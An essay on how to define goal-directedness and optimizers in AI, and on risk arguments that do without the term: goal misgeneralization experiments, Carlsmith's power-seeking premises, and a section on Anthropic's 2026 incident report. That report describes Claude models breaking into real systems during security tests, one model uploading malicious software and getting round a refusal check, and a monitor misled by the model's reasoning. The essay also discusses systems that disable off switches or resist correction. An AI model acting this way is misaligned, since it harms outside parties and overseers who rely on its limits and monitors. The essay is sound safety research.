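*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule that attributes a goal only if no single mechanism covers the same range of behavior. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these and nothing else. A thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism explains everything it does, and the ball fails because gravity and friction explain every roll.

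### Whether a cleverer observer would see agents

If something counts as an agent when treating it as one helps predict its behavior, then whether it is an agent may depend on who is predicting. Dennett wrote in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behavior. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians might be such good physicists that they could predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to people, so by this rule people would not be agents to them.

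Dennett answered in 1981 that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they recognized these movements as an order, they wouldn't see that countless others would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett says anyone is free to ignore the intentional stance, but how well it would work if they adopted it is "perfectly objective".

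That answers the charge that goals exist only in the observer's imagination. But it doesn't draw a sharp line between a ball and an agent, because the intentional stance works a little for all sorts of things. For example, an electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants the best way to the ground, so to protect a water pump, one should offer the lightning a better path.

### Agents and devices

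Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. Describing a system as a device means giving a rule that leads from its inputs to its outputs. Describing it as an agent means giving a goal and assuming that it usually takes the best action for that goal. Each description assigns some probability to the behavior that an observer has seen. If the observer begins by thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

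P(agent, given the behavior) = *G* ÷ (*G* + *D*)

where *G* is the weighted average of the probabilities that the agent descriptions assign to the behavior, and *D* is the same average for the device descriptions.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without any search, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" takes only a few words, while describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

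Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. In their device descriptions, each move depends on the previous move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. In each agent description, the triangle's goal is one of the balloons. The table shows some of their results converted to odds.

| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds in its favor |
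|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to one balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to another, because the first balloon was harder to reach and the longer path gave more evidence. So on this account, a system can count as an agent even if it pursues its goal badly.

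The method also handles trivial objectives if the observer starts by giving complicated descriptions less weight, for example by halving the weight for each extra bit. The goal "do exactly this" is about as long as a direct description of the behavior, so it has no advantage over that description.

But the result still depends on which goals the observer considers and how much computing power they are willing to use. If "keep going around this loop" had been on the list with the balloons, an agent description would have fitted the circling triangle much better. An observer who doesn't care how long a calculation takes can also write a device description from a general planning program and a goal. It will be longer than the agent description only by the fixed length of that program, which limits the agent description's advantage. This is Nozick's objection in mathematical form. Orseau and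 colleagues suggest weakening the effect by penalizing descriptions that take a long time to compute, and they accept that the final probability is subjective.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. For each goal, they construct a family of models that pursue it with different degrees of success, from hopeless to perfect. Each model is as random as its level of success allows, which is where the name "maximum entropy" comes from. For a single decision, the score is

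score = average of log(*p*) − log(1 ÷ number of options)

where *p* is the probability that the best-fitting model in the family gives to the action the system actually takes. For several decisions, the scores add up.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting model also gives this choice a probability of 0.8, so the average of log(*p*) is 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2), or −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln(0.5), or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the score reflects how unlikely the mouse's record is to be an accident.

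MacDermott and colleagues avoid trivial objectives by letting the observer restrict what a goal can be about. If goals could concern the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably would get the highest possible score for the goal of acting as it does. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would teach us little. In their view, goals should concern effects, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

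This restriction doesn't exclude the ball. A ball on a tray that tips left or right with equal probability always reaches the lower end, just as the perfect mouse always reaches the cheese. If we treat the direction in which the ball rolls as its decision, it also scores 0.69, because the two cases have the same mathematical structure.

The ball scores so well because the formula compares predictions based on the goal with random guessing, whereas Dennett compares them with predictions from physics. To match Dennett's rule, we could replace the random guess in the formula with the best physical prediction. The ball's score would then drop to zero for every observer, because physics gives a probability of 1 to its rolling downhill. But the mouse's score would also drop to zero for a Martian who could predict its every movement from its particles.

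### Four choices an observer makes

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of commitments the observer makes beforehand. On a common account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. The paper argues that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on the reference frame.

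We could draw the boundary around a person holding a stick to include the stick or leave it out. What counts as the source of an action depends on which variables we put in a causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged about their own definition of an agent. Whether something has a goal also depends on the observer, because we can attribute a trivial goal to anything. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, and a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior. A fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs is adaptive if we count any change in output, but not if we count only changes in the rule.

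Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. Flint's definition avoids the problem of boundaries by treating the system as a whole, but it still depends on the observer, because whether a billiard table optimizes depends on which target set the observer chooses.

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than their examples support. Suppose a broken thermostat always sends the signal for 20 degrees. Someone who says its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees would expect it to respond when the room gets cold, and it won't. Describing it as always sending the same signal avoids this mistake. They themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, although they think it unclear which principles for choosing are defensible.

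### A stone that craves cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue partly through variations on the mouse that are meant to show that behavioral measures are too permissive:

- The grid contains no cheese. All strategies are equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as looking for it.
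- A stone takes the mouse's place. It can't move, so its behavior is the best it could manage if it craved cheese.
- A black hole takes the cheese's place. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so it looks like a successful collector of black holes.

The measure gives zero in all three cases, so none of them is a serious counterexample. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal that its decisions can't affect, which explains the zero in the missing-cheese case. The score for a single decision can't exceed the logarithm of the number of options. The stone has only one option, so its score can't exceed log(1), which is zero.

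Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem may deal with the stone. They are less sure that it deals with the black hole, because the mouse's choices lead to different states, even though those states all have the same value. But the formula gives zero for the black hole even if the theorem doesn't apply. It subtracts the random guess from the best-fitting model, and the two are the same here because the most random way for the mouse to end up in the black hole is to choose each direction with equal probability.

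They also reply that zero is the highest score available in a grid without cheese, so all behaviors there are equally goal-directed toward cheese. This is true only in the sense that none of them is goal-directed toward cheese at all. They are right that the result for the black hole depends on how we set up the problem. If the goal is to reach it quickly, the mouse's direction matters and the score may be high. But saying the mouse has that goal is a different claim, which we can test by moving the black hole.

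Their other objections are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and in most grids these goals would lead to the same behavior. We can tell some of these goals apart by offering the mouse other food, but there will always be finer distinctions that no experiment has tested.

In the example with two competing mice, a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, we have to model what each mouse expects of the other, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An AI system and the people who might switch it off can also respond to what they expect from each other, so the measure may be impractical in the case that matters most for the risk argument.

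Rajcic and Søgaard are equally skeptical about looking for goals inside a system. They criticize, among others, Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). By Xu and Rivera's measure, a policy is more goal-directed the more likely it is to arise from picking a random reward function and finding a nearly optimal policy for it, relative to picking a policy at random. They train classifiers to estimate ratios of these likelihoods, and they try a related method on the internal activity of language models.

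Rajcic and Søgaard argue against this approach on the grounds that networks can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a good reason not to expect a goal to leave the same signature in every network's weights. It is a weaker reason not to study a particular network's activity while it works, which is how researchers found and altered the Sokoban agents' plans.

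### Answers from 2026

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses these objections by combining behavioral tests with internal ones. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through a grid toward a goal square. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to the model's performance. This suggests it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

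However, when the researchers put a key in a grid that had no door to unlock, the model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, though it still reached the goal square in 98.9 percent. Three-quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key. "It wants to reach the goal square" is therefore a good but incomplete description of the model, and this kind of imprecision worries Rajcic and Søgaard.

Arghal and colleagues then decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the model's position and the goal's. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The map helps show whether a system fails because it lacks the goal or because it lacks the ability, which behavioral tests can't resolve. A model that walks the wrong way because its map misplaces the goal is still pursuing the goal, but a model that walks away from where its map puts the goal probably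 isn't. The researchers still had to decide what to look for in the activity, so this method reduces the observer's role but doesn't remove it.

Other recent work accepts that agency is relative and tries to make the concept useful anyway. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to a choice of what to observe and over how long, and compares systems only when those choices are the same. This is enough for many purposes. If we use the same goals, baseline and time span for Stockfish and the ball, we can say that one is more agent-like than the other without calling either an agent in an absolute sense. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring AI systems on foresight, purpose, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. The scores are meant for holding people accountable, and the paper leaves aside whether the systems are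 conscious. It also notes that developers influence these traits by deciding how much a system remembers, how far ahead it plans and how freely it uses tools.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) takes the opposite view, objecting that interpretations based on the intentional stance vary with how much agency the observer assumes. It looks for a formal theory of how a system determines its own actions. But even if all observers agreed on a test's results, the test might not pick out dangerous systems. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), for instance, speculates that a system is an agent if and only if its observations can influence its actions and its actions can influence its later observations. An ordinary thermostat seems to meet both conditions.

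### Predictions that don't depend on the frame

Observers may disagree about whether the warehouse system that disables its off switch is an agent, but they can agree on whether it is still running a minute after an engineer presses the switch. A Martian might predict this from the motion of particles, a programmer from the code, and a manager from the system's goal, but if their predictions conflict, at least one of them is wrong.

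Frame-dependence therefore threatens arguments that depend on what a system really is. If an AI is an agent only relative to some frames, we can't conclude that it will resist correction because it is "really" an agent, or that it is safe because it is "really" only a device. But the prediction that it will resist correction under particular conditions can still be true or false.

However, Dennett's rule gives us little basis for that prediction. If calling an AI an agent means only that attributing goals to it has worked well so far, we still need a reason to expect this to work in new situations, including those in which the AI could do great harm. In the imaginary maze with red doors, for example, two goals fit every training run equally well but implied different behavior once the doors were blue. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their scores apply only to the range of situations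 in which they are measured, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference takes them to different places.

Experiments can settle some of these disagreements, for example by painting the doors blue or pressing the off switch during a test. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues also helps somewhat with distant goals. If a system's decisions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, then by their measure the system must be at least as goal-directed toward the earlier outcome as toward the later one. An AI working toward an outcome next year should therefore show signs of it in what it brings about tomorrow, provided that people measure the right things.

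Such tests can mislead if the system is deceptively aligned. It would still be either true or false that the system will let people switch it off outside a test, but people wouldn't know which.

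## Risk arguments that do not use the word "optimizer"

We can predict whether an AI will resist correction without settling whether it is an agent. Some people who worry about AI think the arguments for danger don't need the word "optimizer" either. If they are right, a definition broad enough to include a ball in a valley doesn't undermine those arguments.

Shah gave a short version of such an argument in the comments on Matthew Barnett's 2019 forum post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*. An AI system's capabilities might generalize, meaning they keep working in situations unlike those in training, while its objective does not. By "objective", Shah means the one we would attribute to the system from the intentional stance, so the system doesn't have to store an objective or search for ways to achieve it. In the imaginary maze with red doors, a model that still finds its way around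 but heads for red objects has this problem no matter how it works inside.

### The chest-and-keys network

Barnett was criticizing the 2019 definition, which requires an internal search. Barnett's counterexamples included humans, who probably don't meet the definition, and a much simpler case, an agent that moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and the agent earns a reward only for opening chests. If keys are scarce during training, going to the nearest key is a good way to earn rewards.

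A small feedforward network, which passes information once from input to output, could learn to do this. It might follow a wall until a key comes into view, then move toward it. In a maze with far more keys than chests, it would keep collecting keys it can't use. Barnett doubts that such a network optimizes anything, but it would still competently pursue the wrong thing.

Barnett proposed describing the problem as "malign generalization", Hjalmar Wijk's term for a system behaving so badly in new conditions that we would rather it had failed completely. The spare-keys example isn't that harmful, and one reader asked for a realistic example of malign generalization without mesa-optimization. Barnett didn't have one yet, but argued that humans are dangerous without meeting the 2019 definition, so dangerous AI systems don't have to meet it either. The reader objected that people who plan terrorist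 attacks surely compare plans by how well they serve a goal.

Another commenter approached this disagreement by imagining three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escaping. Carol would walk out if she found a door open, but otherwise reads and socializes. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on an escape plan. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which works 90 percent of the time. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail at once, so the prison holds her 99.999 percent of the time. Bob can arrange for them to fail together, and Alice can do so sooner.

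The commenter concluded that a system is dangerous if explicit optimization for a bad goal explains even a modest part of what it does. Shah agreed that Bob is risky but pointed out that the definition affects which remedies people try. If developers expect every dangerous system to store its objective, they may try to find that objective in the network's weights and check it. Shah didn't think this would work for a system like Bob. That is a good reason not to build safety methods around the 2019 definition. But Bob is dangerous because of the hour he spends planning, so the example doesn't show that we can ignore how a system chooses its actions.

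### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this kind of failure in trained agents. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided enemies and crossed obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

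The agent still collected many coins, because a character that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59 percent figure might have mistaken it for an agent that was trying to collect coins but wasn't very good at it.

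"Move right" and "go to the wall" explain the original agent's behavior about equally well, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. Training had also produced a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the component that chose moves and the component that estimated rewards had learned different wrong goals. Anyone who treated the critic's estimates as the agent's objective would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

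The researchers also built a version of Barnett's maze that had twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally, it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue the wrong goal without being a mesa-optimizer, and that they didn't test whether their agents were mesa-optimizers. Their use of feedforward networks doesn't rule it out, because the Leela chess network also processes each position in a single pass and still looks ahead. Predicting that the agent would run past the coin didn't require knowing whether it was a mesa-optimizer.

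More varied training helped. The agent became much better at going for the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels. More variety was needed in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, because the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large part of the maze.

### What later experiments found

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found similar failures in other kinds of systems. In one experiment, an agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck would usually earn a reward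 of about zero, so the agent scored lower by competently following the wrong partner.

They also gave the language model Gopher ten examples in which it had to ask a user for two unknown values before working out a sum. When they asked it to evaluate "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question first.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization excludes a ball rolling downhill, even though it doesn't require an internal representation of a goal. The definition requires the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning roughly that a little further training or a different prompt would make it do the task well. Suppose a miniature golf hole has always had its cup at the lowest point of the green, and someone moves the cup uphill. The ball will still roll reliably to the lowest point and miss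 the cup, and no small adjustment will make it roll uphill. The definition would therefore exclude the ball even if we ignored that it never learned anything.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows mathematically how ordinary training can allow the wrong goal to survive. For example, a mouse might be trained to find cheese that is nearly always in one corner, with scores from 0 to 1. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 1,000, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that stops when the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible can therefore produce this mouse.

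The paper's remedy is to have an adversary choose training mazes in which the mouse's score falls furthest short of the best achievable score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. This provably prevents the failure under ideal training, but current versions of the method only reduce it. The method also requires that developers be able to create situations where the two goals conflict and reward the right behavior there. That is easy in a maze but much harder when the situation is one where an AI could take control from its developers.

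Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether we can predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. They trained 108 agents in small mazes, some to reach one kind of object and others to reach one kind and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, some with colors or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

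The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score, similar to a chess rating, and for about 90 percent of new pairs the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Shape usually mattered more than color, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach yellow lines favored color, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Even so, Brown and Young could predict much of their agents' behavior from the agents' training history, without deciding whether the agents were optimizers.

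These are toy settings, but people use them to explain risks from much larger systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent in the coin experiment as going to the coin's original location, although the test with the permeable wall suggests that it was just moving right. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects such experiments to language models that behave badly on many subjects after further training on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice. This is unintended generalization, but it is less clear that these models have acquired one wrong goal.

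*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two very different goals both fit the training situations, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the unintended goal in other situations. The proof does not show how likely this failure is, which remains unclear.

None of these agents resisted correction. The CoinRun agent, for example, would have done nothing to stop someone from closing the game. Shah's restatement therefore explains how a capable system could end up with a target nobody wanted, but it doesn't by itself explain why people couldn't then correct the system. *The Veto Variable* suggests that the two problems are linked, because whether an agent has a reason to avoid being overruled depends on the goal it actually acquired, even if its designers intended an ordinary one. That reason can affect what the agent does only if the agent can foresee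 that people might overrule it.

### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* includes that ability among its conditions. It concerns systems with three properties. Two of them, agentic planning and strategic awareness, are the ones that gave the warehouse system a reason to disable its switch. The other is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

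1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways that cause great damage, more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
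5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In 2021, Carlsmith gave the whole argument about a 5 percent chance of coming true, and a year later more than 10 percent.

A ball in a valley lacks advanced capability as well as the other two properties. Some more capable systems lack at least two of the three:

| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
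|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No | No | No |
| CoinRun agent | No | Unclear | No |
| AlphaGo | No, because winning at Go brings little power | Yes | No |

The premises also exclude some very dangerous things. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to resist cleanup. Pathogens come closer, since evolution has shaped them to spread, but they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. So Carlsmith's argument avoids Kosoy's complaint that broad definitions put pandemics and AI in the same category.

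This argument relies mostly on its third and fourth premises, whereas the three-step argument relied mostly on the claim that optimizers resist correction. Supporting these premises requires evidence about how developers train AI systems and what those systems learn to pursue. Thorstad's and Tarsney's doubts about power-seeking still apply to them, so removing the word "optimizer" doesn't make the conclusion more likely. But nobody can now refute the argument by pointing out that a ball meets some definition of optimization, or establish it by showing that an AI does.

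### Four break-ins during security tests

In 2021, Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. By 2026, AI systems were working alone for many hours on tasks that involved real computer networks. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models' task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional company. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

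Anthropic attributed the models' behavior to biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence in ways that justified what they were already doing, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other AI systems or tried to evade oversight.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public repository while writing that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded this at only about 1 percent of its steps. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to admit possible harm but hardly changed what it did.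 When a message told it outright that its target was real, it always abandoned that route, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

Calling Mythos 5 an optimizer would have added little to the finding that it was reckless. On Flint's definition, it almost certainly belonged to an optimizing system, since it kept returning to the same task after many setbacks, but the same is true of a model that works hard on a task and harms nobody. To apply the 2019 definition, the researchers would have had to find a search process and a stored objective inside the model, and they could see that it was reckless without doing so.

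Calling the models optimizers would also have obscured differences in how they responded to correction. Anthropic reran parts of three incidents with an automatic check that refused dangerous actions. Mythos 5 often tried to get around a refusal with simple changes. Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, and an unreleased research model seldom tried to continue its attack. All three had worked persistently toward a target for hours, so a broad definition would cover all of them.

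The idea behind Flint's definition is more useful here than the label "optimizer" because it directs attention to which disturbances a system can absorb. Anthropic tested an important one, a reminder to stay within the task's limits. The reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. The model's own recent activity had weakened the instruction's effect.

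Identifying specific properties also helped the researchers look for a remedy. They compared Mythos 5 with a version that had received more training on when to respect limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. If the researchers had known only that the model was an optimizer, they probably would not have known what to change.

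### Whether the concept comes back under other names

Shah's restatement still contains the word "objective", and Carlsmith's premises rely on plans and objectives. A critic could say that these words serve the same purpose as "optimizer" and have the same problems. The terminology of Langosco and colleagues partly illustrates this. They chose the term "goal misgeneralization" partly to avoid depending on a notion of optimization, but they explain in a footnote that by "goal" they mean goal-directed, or "optimizing", behavior.

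Their formal definition also uses the method that Orseau and colleagues developed to compare agents with devices. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its path there is more probable under the agent descriptions than under the device descriptions. This worked well in a simple grid, where a path to the goal's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of coming from an agent, compared with about 7 percent for a path that wandered at random after the starting point changed. But Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the list of possible goals is generally hard and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

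Anthropic had a similar difficulty with "belief". In July 2026, it reported that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the models said. If Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, better evidence that it wasn't might have prevented the harm, but such evidence would have helped less if the model didn't much care. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

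We could try to avoid "optimizer" and all similar words. Carlsmith notes that one can speak directly about AI systems that cause catastrophes, without mentioning agency or objectives, but then asks why anyone should expect AI systems to cause them. Similarly, the term "malign generalization" describes how badly a system might behave in new conditions without explaining why it would.

A researcher who worked on the 2019 paper replied to Barnett along these lines, agreeing that calling a system an "optimizer" assumes too much. The researcher was happy to drop the claim that optimization is a good description of agents, but wanted to keep the claim that a trained system's own goals generally differ from the criterion by which training selected it. Almost any account of goals allows for that difference, including one based only on the intentional stance. The CoinRun agent supports this reply.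 Training selected it for collecting coins, but it moved right, and we can see the difference without agreeing on what a goal is.

So the critic is right that part of the concept comes back, but the arguments now rely on it for less. "Optimizer" was supposed to pick out a class of systems that all resist correction, so a single harmless optimizer was a counterexample. In Shah's argument, "objective" only has to help us predict what a particular system will do when conditions change. Such a prediction can fail, as "go to the wall" did when the agent ran through the wall. Carlsmith's standard for planning is also about prediction. A ball that optimizes without planning is therefore not a counterexample to either argument.

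### The case for a deliberately wide concept

If we can infer danger without the word "optimizer", a broad definition may even have an advantage over a narrow one, because it is less likely to give false reassurance. An inspector who looked for a stored objective in Barnett's key-collecting network might find none and approve it, although the network would pursue the wrong thing once keys became plentiful. The same mistake would matter more if the network controlled a chemical plant.

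Shah distinguished three versions of the worry. The broadest is that a trained system might behave badly in some arbitrary way in new conditions. A narrower version is that it might pursue a goal other than the intended one. The narrowest is that it contains an explicit search, an explicit world model and an explicit utility function. Shah wanted people to test their safety proposals against the possibility that a system pursues the wrong goal, by whatever means. If they erred, he preferred that they worry about the broadest version, but he was concerned that most readers of the 2019 paper worried about the narrowest.

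Another forum commenter goes further and proposes a category that covers anything that has preferences and uses its capabilities to influence what happens. It includes AI systems, people, companies and, in some sense, a bottle cap, which makes water more likely to stay in the bottle. The commenter finds this breadth a little frustrating but would rather start with too many systems and then study how they differ. A system that optimizes nothing itself can still be dangerous if someone has optimized it well enough for a dangerous job.

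Anthropic's monitoring shows that putting something in the wrong category can make it seem safe, although the category in that case was "simulated" rather than "not an optimizer". One automatic monitor read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions and flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

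A broad definition of optimization gives inspectors far more to examine. They can keep the work manageable by starting with what a system could do if it went wrong, which lets them skip bottle caps and balls without first deciding whether either one optimizes. But the definition can only help them decide where to look, not predict what a particular system would do if someone tried to switch it off.
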